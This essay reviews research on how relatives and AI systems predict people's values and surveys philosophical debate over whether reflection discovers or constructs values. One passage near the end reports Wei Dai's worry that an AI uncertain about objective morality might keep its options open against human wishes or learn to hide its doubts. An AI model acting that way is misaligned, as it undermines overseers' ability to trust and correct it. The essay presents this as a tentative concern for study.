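Hospitals often depend on people's models of one another. When a patient can't speak for himself, doctors may ask a relative what he would have chosen. Nobody can check the relative's answer while the patient is unconscious, so researchers study people who can answer for themselves. They describe a situation, such as a coma after a stroke, and ask each person which treatments he would want. Separately, they ask a relative to predict his answers.

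In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies of this kind. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives and 19,526 predictions, mostly about treatments needed to keep the patient alive. The relatives were right 68 percent of the time. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, relatives whom the patients had chosen did no better than those the law assigned, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't significantly help. Another review found that people predicted more accurately when the scenarios were more extreme.

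*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports similar figures for studies in which patients imagined losing their mental abilities, with a median of 71 percent and a range of 33 to 100. The evidence about conversations is more mixed there. In a 1994 study by Sulmasy and colleagues, relatives who had discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate. But *I Wish I Knew*, from 2025, says such discussions mostly just make relatives less likely to answer "I don't know."

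A figure like 68 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how well a stranger would do. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* questioned 200 pairs about imagined strokes. When the choice was between a drug that dissolves clots and no treatment, relatives were right 96 percent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. Researchers use a number called kappa to correct for this. The relatives also predicted "yes" 195 times. If their guesses had had nothing to do with the individual patients, they would still have agreed with them about 95.1 percent of the time, so

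κ = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) = 0.18,

on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. When the alternative to the drug was a procedure to remove the clot, 19 patients wanted the procedure, and relatives predicted this for only 2 of them.

So the relatives in this study knew what most people want but had little idea who the exceptions were. This is roughly what we would expect if people share a model of people in general and adjust it only slightly for each individual. The result supports Armstrong's claim that the model is shared, but it should make Nadia's sister less confident that she knows how Nadia differs from most people.

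Relatives also rely on their own preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Some of their errors may have come from being more or less willing to take risks than their partner. Other errors may occur because the patient hadn't yet formed a preference. If he formed one about ventilators only when a researcher asked him, his wife could hardly have known it beforehand.

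### Seeing the values we approve of

Observers also tend to see their own moral views in other people. Newman, Bloom and Knobe studied this in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014) by asking participants about a person's "true self", meaning who he is deep down. Participants were more likely to say that a person's true self had come out when his behaviour changed for the better than when it changed for the worse. Those who disagreed about what counts as better also disagreed about the true self. For example, when a man believed that homosexuality is wrong but was attracted to other men, liberals were more likely than conservatives to say that his attraction belonged to his true self.

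Praise and blame affect judgements about intentions as well. In an experiment Knobe published in 2003, the chairman of a company approves a profitable new programme and says he doesn't care at all how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 percent of participants said he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped the environment, only 23 percent said he had helped it intentionally, although his attitude was the same.

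These results make it more likely that Nadia's sister says Nadia "really" wants to stop partly because the sister herself thinks smoking is bad. They also complicate the proposal to learn the shared model. De Freitas and colleagues (2018) found that people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia also tend to see the true self as good. People in many places may follow the same rule and still reach opposite conclusions, because each person applies it using their own morals. A machine that learned the rule faithfully would confuse what Nadia values with what is worth valuing, or with what somebody thinks is worth valuing.

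One reply is that we can correct for this once we know about it. If people with opposite moral views ascribe the same wish to someone, their approval probably isn't the reason. Liberals and conservatives can agree that the man in the experiment believes one thing, feels another, and suffers for it. But keeping only what they agree on leaves out the claim about what he really wants, which both sides considered the important one.

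### Machines that predict people

Language models learn from large amounts of text in which people explain one another's behaviour, so they may already have picked up much of the shared model. To test how well they apply it to individuals, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They gave each interview to a language model and had it answer a large social survey as that person. Its answers matched the person's about 69 percent of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81 percent of the time, so the language model predicted their answers about 85 percent as well as they reproduced them.

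Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results from a larger set of tests. They built "digital twins" of people who had already answered hundreds of questions, and put both the people and their twins through 19 new studies. Across 164 measures, the average correlation between a person's answers and her twin's was only about 0.2. Detailed information about a person helped to show how she differed from other people, but did little to improve predictions of her exact answers. The two results may differ partly because Park's survey asked mostly about social attitudes and habits, which an interview about someone's life is likely to reveal. Newer models have since surpassed the ones both teams used, so current systems may do better.

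A machine can also predict choices without ascribing values to anyone. Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' own models did in almost every experiment. That might be enough if we wanted only predictions, but helping Nadia also requires knowing which of her predictable actions she wants help with, and Centaur's predictions don't include that.

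Doctors and philosophers have proposed using machines to help with the decisions that relatives now make for patients. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues reported that a simple rule based on what most people want predicted patients' choices about as well as their relatives did. Rid and Wendler developed the idea in 2014 as the "patient preference predictor". Earp and colleagues (2024) suggested a personal version, in which a language model would learn from the patient's own writing and records. This could in principle identify patients whose unusual wishes their relatives miss, though the results from digital twins suggest that it won't be easy.

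More accurate predictions might not settle who should decide. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided based on what was best for the patient, not what the patient would have chosen. Many interviewees thought relatives should determine how to make the decision, even if that went against the patient's preferences. So when relatives say what a patient would have wanted, they may be doing more than predicting the patient's answer.

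### Unfamiliar cases

Armstrong expects the shared way of reading people to fail outside typical situations. In a footnote to *Is my result wrong?*, he says he would call the world of *Star Trek* more typical than seventh-century China, because *Star Trek*'s aliens are mostly modern humans with one feature exaggerated. Real people from another time or culture can be harder to read than those aliens. He cites a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans tended to explain people's actions by their character, while Indians gave more weight to circumstances. An observer who blames Nadia's character will probably side with the friend, and one who blames the shop on her way home will probably side with the sister.

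As a practical example, he describes programmers who try to detect clickbait by collecting sample articles, training a program on them, and adjusting it until the results look right. They rely throughout on their own sense of which articles people click on but don't really want to read. This works as long as readers are like the programmers and new articles are like the samples. If either changes, the program has no access to the judgement the programmers used to pick the samples.

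People care about far more than their behaviour reveals. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that values have a rational structure, so an observer can infer some of a person's values from their other values, even in some unfamiliar cases. For example, Nadia's sister knows that Nadia worries about her lungs, likes the company on the office steps, and hates the craving. From that, she could make a good guess about what Nadia would think of an inhaler that gave her nicotine without harming her lungs.

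This should work well when the new thing is a means to something Nadia already values, or a threat to it. It is less useful when her existing values don't determine an answer. Her sister could know everything Nadia cares about today and still be unable to work out whether Nadia would want a copy of her mind to go on living after her death. Her sister could give an answer, and friends might agree with it, but there may not yet be a right answer.

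### Accurate about what?

If the sister's model of Nadia can be accurate, it seems there must be something about Nadia for it to match. In that case, the proposal relies on a fact about what Nadia values instead of replacing it. The studies of patients avoid this problem by comparing relatives' predictions with patients' own answers to a question. "Accurate" is then clear, but it means only that the relative predicted the answer, and people can be wrong about their own values.

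The sister's model can agree with other people's models and still be wrong, because people can share a mistake, as doctors did about choleric patients. A historian can learn to cast horoscopes exactly as astrologers did and learn nothing about the future. But unlike astrologers, people who ascribe values to one another often make good predictions, especially in clear cases. This is a reason to think they are tracking something, although it may be a loose pattern with no exact ranking behind it.

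A critic commenting on *Humans aren't agents* made the related argument that anyone who builds a machine to do something wants something from it. If that person says it would be bad for the machine to assume that people want things, they have to explain what "bad" means, and they will probably end up saying that people wouldn't get what they want. Steiner replied that people do want things in the ordinary sense, even though no single description of their wants is privileged. It wouldn't help to say that the description a person finally acts on must have been the true one, because "whatever I do is what I wanted" can't help someone decide what to do.

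The critic largely accepted this, but added that the brain must have some way of weighing its different models of what it wants, and that we might study that process and decide whether we approve of it. This brings back some of the original project, since it means looking for a fact about how Nadia's mind works as well as what people say about her.

For much of what people want, it makes little difference which project we choose. Nadia, her sister and her friend all say that she would rather not get lung disease, and a machine that had learned only how they model one another would treat her accordingly. It would be less help with the argument about smoking. It could tell the sister and the friend that they disagree because one thinks stopping is harder than the other does and one disapproves of smoking more. They might find this very useful, and one of them might change her mind, but the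 machine would have no further grounds for saying which of them was right. Nadia could read its explanation too, and might then no longer describe herself the way the machine had learned.

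## Whether reflection finds values or makes them

Suppose Nadia does read the machine's explanation and spends a winter thinking it over. She had always said her health mattered more than ten minutes with her colleagues. By spring she has decided that company matters more, and she would give up a few years of life for it. She tells her sister that she now sees what's important. Her sister thinks Nadia has talked herself into it.

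There are four main accounts of what Nadia was doing that winter. She may have been working out what she would value if she were better informed and thought more clearly. She may have been building new values out of the ones she already had. She may have been finding out what is good, which would be the same whatever she valued. Or she may have been looking for a kind of goodness that doesn't exist.

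### The case for each account

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves a glass of milk because he wants something familiar. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that milk is hard to digest and will make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with full knowledge of his body and his situation. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want him to want.

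We can call the values a person would have after such improvements her idealised values. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) explains the idea's appeal with two examples. Loeb would stop wanting to drink from a glass if he learned it held poison, and he would stop wanting to see a man hanged if he learned the man was the defence attorney and not the accused. Each change seems like progress, and the new information seems to explain why. So a person can be wrong about what to want, even if nothing exists beyond her own psychology and the ordinary facts.

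Lewis thought that valuing something was desiring to desire it, and he required the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Michael Smith added in *Internal Reasons* (1995) that we should ask the ideal self for advice, not copy him. If Watson's defeated squash player were calm and rational, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. In his present state he might well hit his opponent if he walked over, so his ideal self would advise him to leave the court. Smith also expected fully rational people to end up wanting the same things.

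Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed building a powerful machine around this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Suppose a man chooses box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, he wants box B. Yudkowsky's machine would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. He acknowledged that people might not agree even then. He called unpredictability in what a person would end up wanting "spread".

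Sharon Street's constructivism doesn't rely on an ideal self. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), she holds that a person's reasons to act are those that follow from the values she already has, together with the ordinary facts. Suppose Nadia says that she is determined to see Rome, knows that she can't get there without a ticket, and sees no reason whatever to buy one. Street would say that Nadia doesn't really value seeing Rome, because caring about the means is part of valuing the end. On this account, the standards for judging Nadia's values come from her own valuing, so nobody has to explain why she should obey a better-informed stranger. The drawback is that someone with monstrous values makes no mistake if those values fit together perfectly. Street accepts this even for an imagined Caligula who wants above all to torture people for fun.

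Derek Parfit thought it obvious that some perfectly consistent people are making a mistake. He imagined a man who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain he will feel on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about pain or the calendar, and more reflection might never change his mind. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, whatever they want.

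David Enoch reached a similar view in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) by considering what it is like to deliberate. When Nadia spent the winter wondering how to live, it seemed to her that she was trying to get something right. If she had believed that choosing an answer would make it correct, she could have tossed a coin. Enoch argues that we can't deliberate sincerely without assuming that some truths about what to do don't depend on us. He thinks this entitles us to believe in such truths, just as physicists may believe in electrons because they can't explain their results without them.

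In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie agreed with the realists that moral judgements claim to describe something that holds whatever anyone wants. But he thought that no such thing exists and that the claims are therefore all false, a view philosophers call error theory. If Mackie is right and Nadia was looking for goodness, she was looking for something that doesn't exist, like the astronomers who searched for the planet Vulcan. Mackie could take moral talk at face value without adding anything to the world that science describes.

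### Comparing whole lives

Lonnie only has to learn about his stomach, but Nadia is asking how to live, so her ideal self would have to know what each of her possible lives would be like. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that this requirement makes the approach unworkable.

We can't learn what some lives are like from a description, so ideal Nadia would have to live them, or do something very close to it. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, she brings memories of forty other lives to the life of a nun who has never left her village, so she can't find out what that life is like for someone who has known nothing else. If she instead forgets each life before she starts the next, and recovers all the memories at the end, she has forty verdicts from forty women with different tastes. The nun loved the silence, and the nightclub owner would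 have hated it. Knowing all about both lives doesn't tell her how much weight to give each verdict.

Sobel also suggests that an ideal self might look at our actual lives and think we would be better off dead. Murphy (1999) quotes a more general point behind these puzzles, that the limits idealisation removes help give us our capacity to value things as we do.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal of full information as a bird's-eye view of all our possible lives, including how each would look to us as we led it. She doubts that anyone could have such a view. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains why by comparing two choices. Someone who chooses licorice ice cream over peach keeps the tastes she had, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathy for others and a life of determined obtuseness is choosing which of her sensibilities to develop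 and which to stifle. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own, and so no basis for preferring either.

Rosati also asks why we should care what such an adviser wants. The adviser needs empathy to understand how a blunt woman's remarks hurt her friends, but the woman may have none, and then she may not care what the adviser wants. Norlin compares this to a man who hates chocolate and doesn't need to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of him is obsessed with it.

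Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that the adviser is puzzling to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also points out that the objections apply to an adviser who knows everything about a person's options, but not to one who knows only what that person can know. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers the related complaint that these accounts identify a person with her present motives and so can't help her decide what kind of person to become. He argues that her wish to become a different kind of person is one of her present motives, which the adviser can take into account.

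Another proposal does without the neutral judge. According to *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while leading it, not on how you would have felt about it had you never led it. That seems sensible as an account of well-being, but the nun and the nightclub owner may both be happy, and Nadia would still have to decide which of their lives she wants.

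The limited version survives these objections best. Nadia can ask what she would want if she were rested, sober and aware of the facts that a person like her could take in. But this version of her is less idealized than Lonnie-Plus, and two sensible people could disagree about which conditions to include.

### Who chooses the ideal?

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that it would be hard to say what counts as an improvement even if the ideal self could understand everything. We can make a robot cleverer and check that its written goal hasn't changed, but people have no written goal to check. A person's idealised values are supposed to be whatever the procedure produces, so we can't reject a procedure for changing them, even if the procedure is brainwashing, which we do want to reject.

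Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. Before reading it, he can reasonably call this brainwashing, even though he would later think the novel had opened his eyes. Full information would seem to include the novel, but it isn't obvious that his ideal self should read it.

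Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why anyone who denies independent truths about value should insist on ideal conditions. We check a watch's batteries because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, flat batteries wouldn't matter. Lonnie's case has a good answer, since he wants to feel better and needs the facts to know how. That answer doesn't extend to the novel, which changes the altruist's aim.

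Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a procedure. The first is to use the same one for everybody, most plausibly asking what each person would want if they knew everything. But a Nadia who knew everything would be more like a god than like Nadia. Few people would decide whether to put down an old dog by asking what the dog would want if it were vastly more intelligent, and Carlsmith wonders why people should be different. Knowing everything also wouldn't tell Nadia how to settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake.

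We could use the procedure that Nadia favours now, but she may not favour any single one, and we would be assuming that her opinion about procedures, unlike her other opinions, can't be mistaken. We could instead use the procedure that she would favour if she were idealised, but we would already need a procedure to idealise her. We could at least require that the person a procedure produces approve of it, but that test is too easy to pass, because someone we had brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

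More checking doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose Nadia's values are whatever ten copies of her would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten checking each step. We could always ask for a hundred copies, or for someone to check the checkers.

A reader of the essay suggested that Nadia take small steps, first dealing with obvious obstacles such as exhaustion and danger, then letting the person she became choose the next step. Sensible people seem to proceed this way. But the reader admitted that the easy steps run out, leaving hard questions about which kinds of improvement are best. Even an early step can change the balance between a person's conflicting wishes.

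Carlsmith concludes that our hypothetical selves are only advisers. When a friend worried that his ideal self might turn out to resemble Voldemort, Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self. In his view, a person eventually has to choose what to be, and there is no prior standard that she could fail to meet. Carlsmith says he hasn't worked out how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one. This is a serious gap, because Nadia's sister suspects her of choosing arbitrarily.

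### The same two experiences in a different order

Carlsmith also worries that a person might end up with different values depending on the order in which she learned things. This could happen even if she made no errors.

Suppose Nadia starts by giving her health and her colleagues' company equal weight, at 5 each. In the coming year she will nurse her father through lung disease, which supports health, and spend a summer in which the people on the office steps become her closest friends, which supports company. Each experience adds 2 to the value it supports, unless that value already weighs less than the other. Then she interprets the experience in light of the stronger value, which gains 1 instead.

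| | Health | Company |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 |
| After her father's illness | 7 | 5 |
| And then the summer | 8 | 5 |
| At the start | 5 | 5 |
| After the summer | 5 | 7 |
| And then her father's illness | 5 | 8 |

If Nadia's father falls ill first, she spends the summer noticing her new friends' coughs. If the summer comes first, she notices at the hospital which of his friends came to visit. Both versions of Nadia have been through the same two events and know the same facts, but one puts health first and the other puts company first. Going through both events again would move them further apart, to 11 against 5 in favor of health for one and in favor of company for the other.

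The order matters here because the first experience affects what she takes from the second. If each experience always added 2 to the value it supports, she would finish with 7 and 7 in either order.

Learning about a fixed fact should work more like that. Suppose there is already a fact about which of the two Nadia values more, and she begins by thinking each answer equally likely. Let her distress at her father's illness be twice as likely if she values health more, and her joy in the summer three times as likely if she values company more. The odds that she values health more are then

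1/1 × 2/1 × 1/3 = 2/3,

and they come out the same in either order, because multiplication doesn't care about order. So if the order of someone's experiences decides what she ends up valuing, that is some evidence that she is making her values and not finding them.

It isn't conclusive, because first impressions also distort judgements about ordinary facts, such as whether a defendant is guilty, and jurors don't create the guilt. But we know roughly how a fair juror would treat the evidence he hears second. To say that one version of Nadia was distorted, we would need to know how an undistorted Nadia would have responded to her second experience, and every version of her comes to it with some history.

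### Whether desires converge on anything

A commenter raised the same issue under the first post by Wentworth and Lorell, which treats reward signals as evidence about a person's values. The commenter agreed that desires shift as people learn and think, but doubted that those desires gradually approach some fact, as the word "learning" implies.

The reply was that the post claimed only that the brain models the world as though the person's values existed, and tries to learn about them in the usual way, whether or not they do. Similarly, a reasoner whose designers made it certain that it lives in the Game of Life, but connected it to a webcam, would try to track patterns moving across a grid that doesn't exist. If people work this way, Nadia would say "I see now" with equal conviction whether or not there was anything to see, so her sense of discovery is little evidence that there was.

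Another participant thought the idea of discovering values was mistaken. If he tried escamoles and enjoyed them, he would learn something about escamoles, and it would be pointless to ask whether he had always liked them. He compared a teenager's changing values to wine maturing in a barrel, which doesn't turn into something it had been all along. Someone replied that before tasting escamoles, the man had no value for them in particular, but he may have had a way of revising his values that would have led him to like them in almost any normal circumstances.

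This seems the most useful framing because it lets us ask about one value at a time. Nadia would want to avoid lung disease after almost any year she might have, so reflection can fairly count as finding that value. Whether she puts health above company may depend on which month her father falls ill, and reflection may then be making that priority rather than finding it.

People may also fail to converge on the same values. Another commenter on the post expected that, even after as much reflection as possible, some people would choose a machine that gave them blissful illusions and others would be horrified by it. He couldn't see how either group could show that the other had misread its own rewards.

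One could argue that Nadia should trust a long process of reflection anyway. If all such processes arrive at the same values, she loses by ignoring them, and if they don't, she loses nothing by trusting one. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that this holds only for people who have no firm views yet. Someone who already cares deeply about something could lose that value through a process whose result was partly accidental.

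### Goodness that doesn't depend on us

If realists are right, there is a standard by which at least one of the two Nadias is mistaken. Mackie's best-known objection to realism, the argument from queerness, is that goodness of the realist kind would be unlike anything else in the universe, since it would give everyone who knew about it a reason to act, whatever they wanted. We would also need a faculty quite different from our senses or ordinary reasoning to detect it. Mackie thought it much more likely that people project their own attitudes onto the world.

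Realists often answer that reasons for belief are just as strange. Wet footprints in the hall give Nadia a reason to believe that someone has come in, even if she would rather not believe it. If facts can give us reasons for belief regardless of what we want, it is hard to see why they couldn't give us reasons for action in the same way. Mackie can't easily give up reasons for belief, since he offers his argument as a reason to believe error theory. This is a good reply to the charge of strangeness, but it doesn't show that reasons for action exist, and some error theorists doubt both kinds of reason.

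Other critics ask why, even if goodness exists, we should trust our views about it. Dale and Saad illustrate this kind of argument with a case inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true, but you have lost your grounds for holding it. According to debunking arguments, learning that evolution shaped our views about goodness undermines our grounds for them in the same way.

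Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) is the most influential of them. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, including the care of their own children. Street asks realists how that influence is related to the independent truths about value. If the two are unrelated, it would be an astonishing coincidence for the attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce to be correct as well. If they are related, the obvious explanation is that our ancestors did better because they could perceive these truths. But biologists can explain it more simply, since people who felt strongly that they should look after their children left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct.

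Street's constructivism avoids the dilemma because it makes truths about value depend on our attitudes. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. Nobody worries that history has given us false beliefs about which fork to use, because our attitudes determine what good manners are.

Enoch replies that our values could match what is good without our perceiving goodness and without coincidence. Suppose that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection pushes creatures towards valuing things that help them survive, and so towards valuing things that are good, although goodness itself never influences anyone. One objection is that Enoch's starting point, that survival is good, is just the sort of belief evolution would have given him. He can answer that nobody can check eyesight without eventually relying on eyesight. But we also have a detailed account of how eyes respond to objects, and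 he has nothing similar for goodness. His reply shows that a realist's beliefs can be consistent with each other, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who has taken the dilemma seriously.

But most philosophers reject Mackie's conclusion. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, 62 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 percent towards anti-realism, compared with 56 and 28 percent in 2009. Moral realism covers several views. On a more detailed question, 32 percent favoured naturalist realism, which identifies moral facts with facts about the natural world, and 27 percent favoured non-naturalism, the view that Parfit and Enoch defend. Constructivism got 21 percent and error theory 5 percent. Few philosophers, then, think that all moral claims are false, but most don't accept the kind of goodness that Mackie found strange.

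### What realism would leave open about Nadia

Even if realists are right, and health really does matter more than ten minutes on the office steps, that doesn't show that Nadia's sister is right. She said that Nadia *wants* to stop, and what is worth valuing can differ from what Nadia values.

If realism is true, what is important does not change when Nadia changes her mind. Her conclusion in the spring could then accurately describe what she had come to value and still be wrong about what is important.

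Some philosophers tie the two questions more closely together. According to Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), James Griffin held that it is reasonable to desire only what is good. If we knew that Nadia was reasonable, we could infer something about her desires from what is good. But we would already have to know her desires to tell whether she was reasonable. If Smith is right that fully rational people would all want the same things, Nadia's sister could learn what an ideal Nadia would want by studying anyone's ideal self, but she still wouldn't know what Nadia wants this spring. Moral truths are also unlikely to settle whether Nadia should love swimming more than birdwatching.

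### Acting while the question is open

Nadia has to decide about the cigarettes before philosophers agree on any of this. Wei Dai asked Carlsmith whether idealisation might serve as an interim view until somebody works out the real nature of morality. Carlsmith said he had once thought so, because careful reflection is our best chance of finding independent truths about value if there are any, and idealised values may be all there is to find if there aren't. He no longer thinks that "just reflect properly" is clear enough to be neutral between those two possibilities.

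Dai is less willing than Carlsmith to rule anything out. Carlsmith thinks realists' inability to explain how we would know about goodness counts heavily against them. Dai thinks it is only weak evidence against them, because there may be an explanation that people haven't been clever enough to find.

He recommends that people this uncertain build up resources, such as money and knowledge, that would be useful whatever the answer turned out to be, and meanwhile avoid anything that might be a moral catastrophe. He calls this option value maximisation.

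Dai worries that a philosophically able AI system would reason the same way. If there might be an objective morality that conflicts with what humans want, the system couldn't be certain that it ought to serve humans, and it might start keeping its options open. Training it to be loyal could then damage its reasoning. It might become a confident anti-realist because that view removes the doubt, or it might learn to hide its doubts. A commenter suggested using one system to do the philosophy and another to carry out people's instructions, so that neither would face the conflict. Dai presents the argument as recent and says he is unsure how much weight to give it.

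His advice gives Nadia's sister a better argument than her original one. She can point out that Nadia could take up smoking again after quitting, but might not recover from the lung damage if she continues. She no longer has to claim to know what Nadia really wants, and the argument is a strong one for someone who doesn't yet know what she will value at sixty.

But keeping options open also has a drawback. The people on the steps will change jobs, so Nadia can't postpone her afternoons with them until the philosophers have finished their work. If she has already decided that those afternoons matter most, following her sister's argument would mean giving up something she cares about now for the sake of values she may never have.
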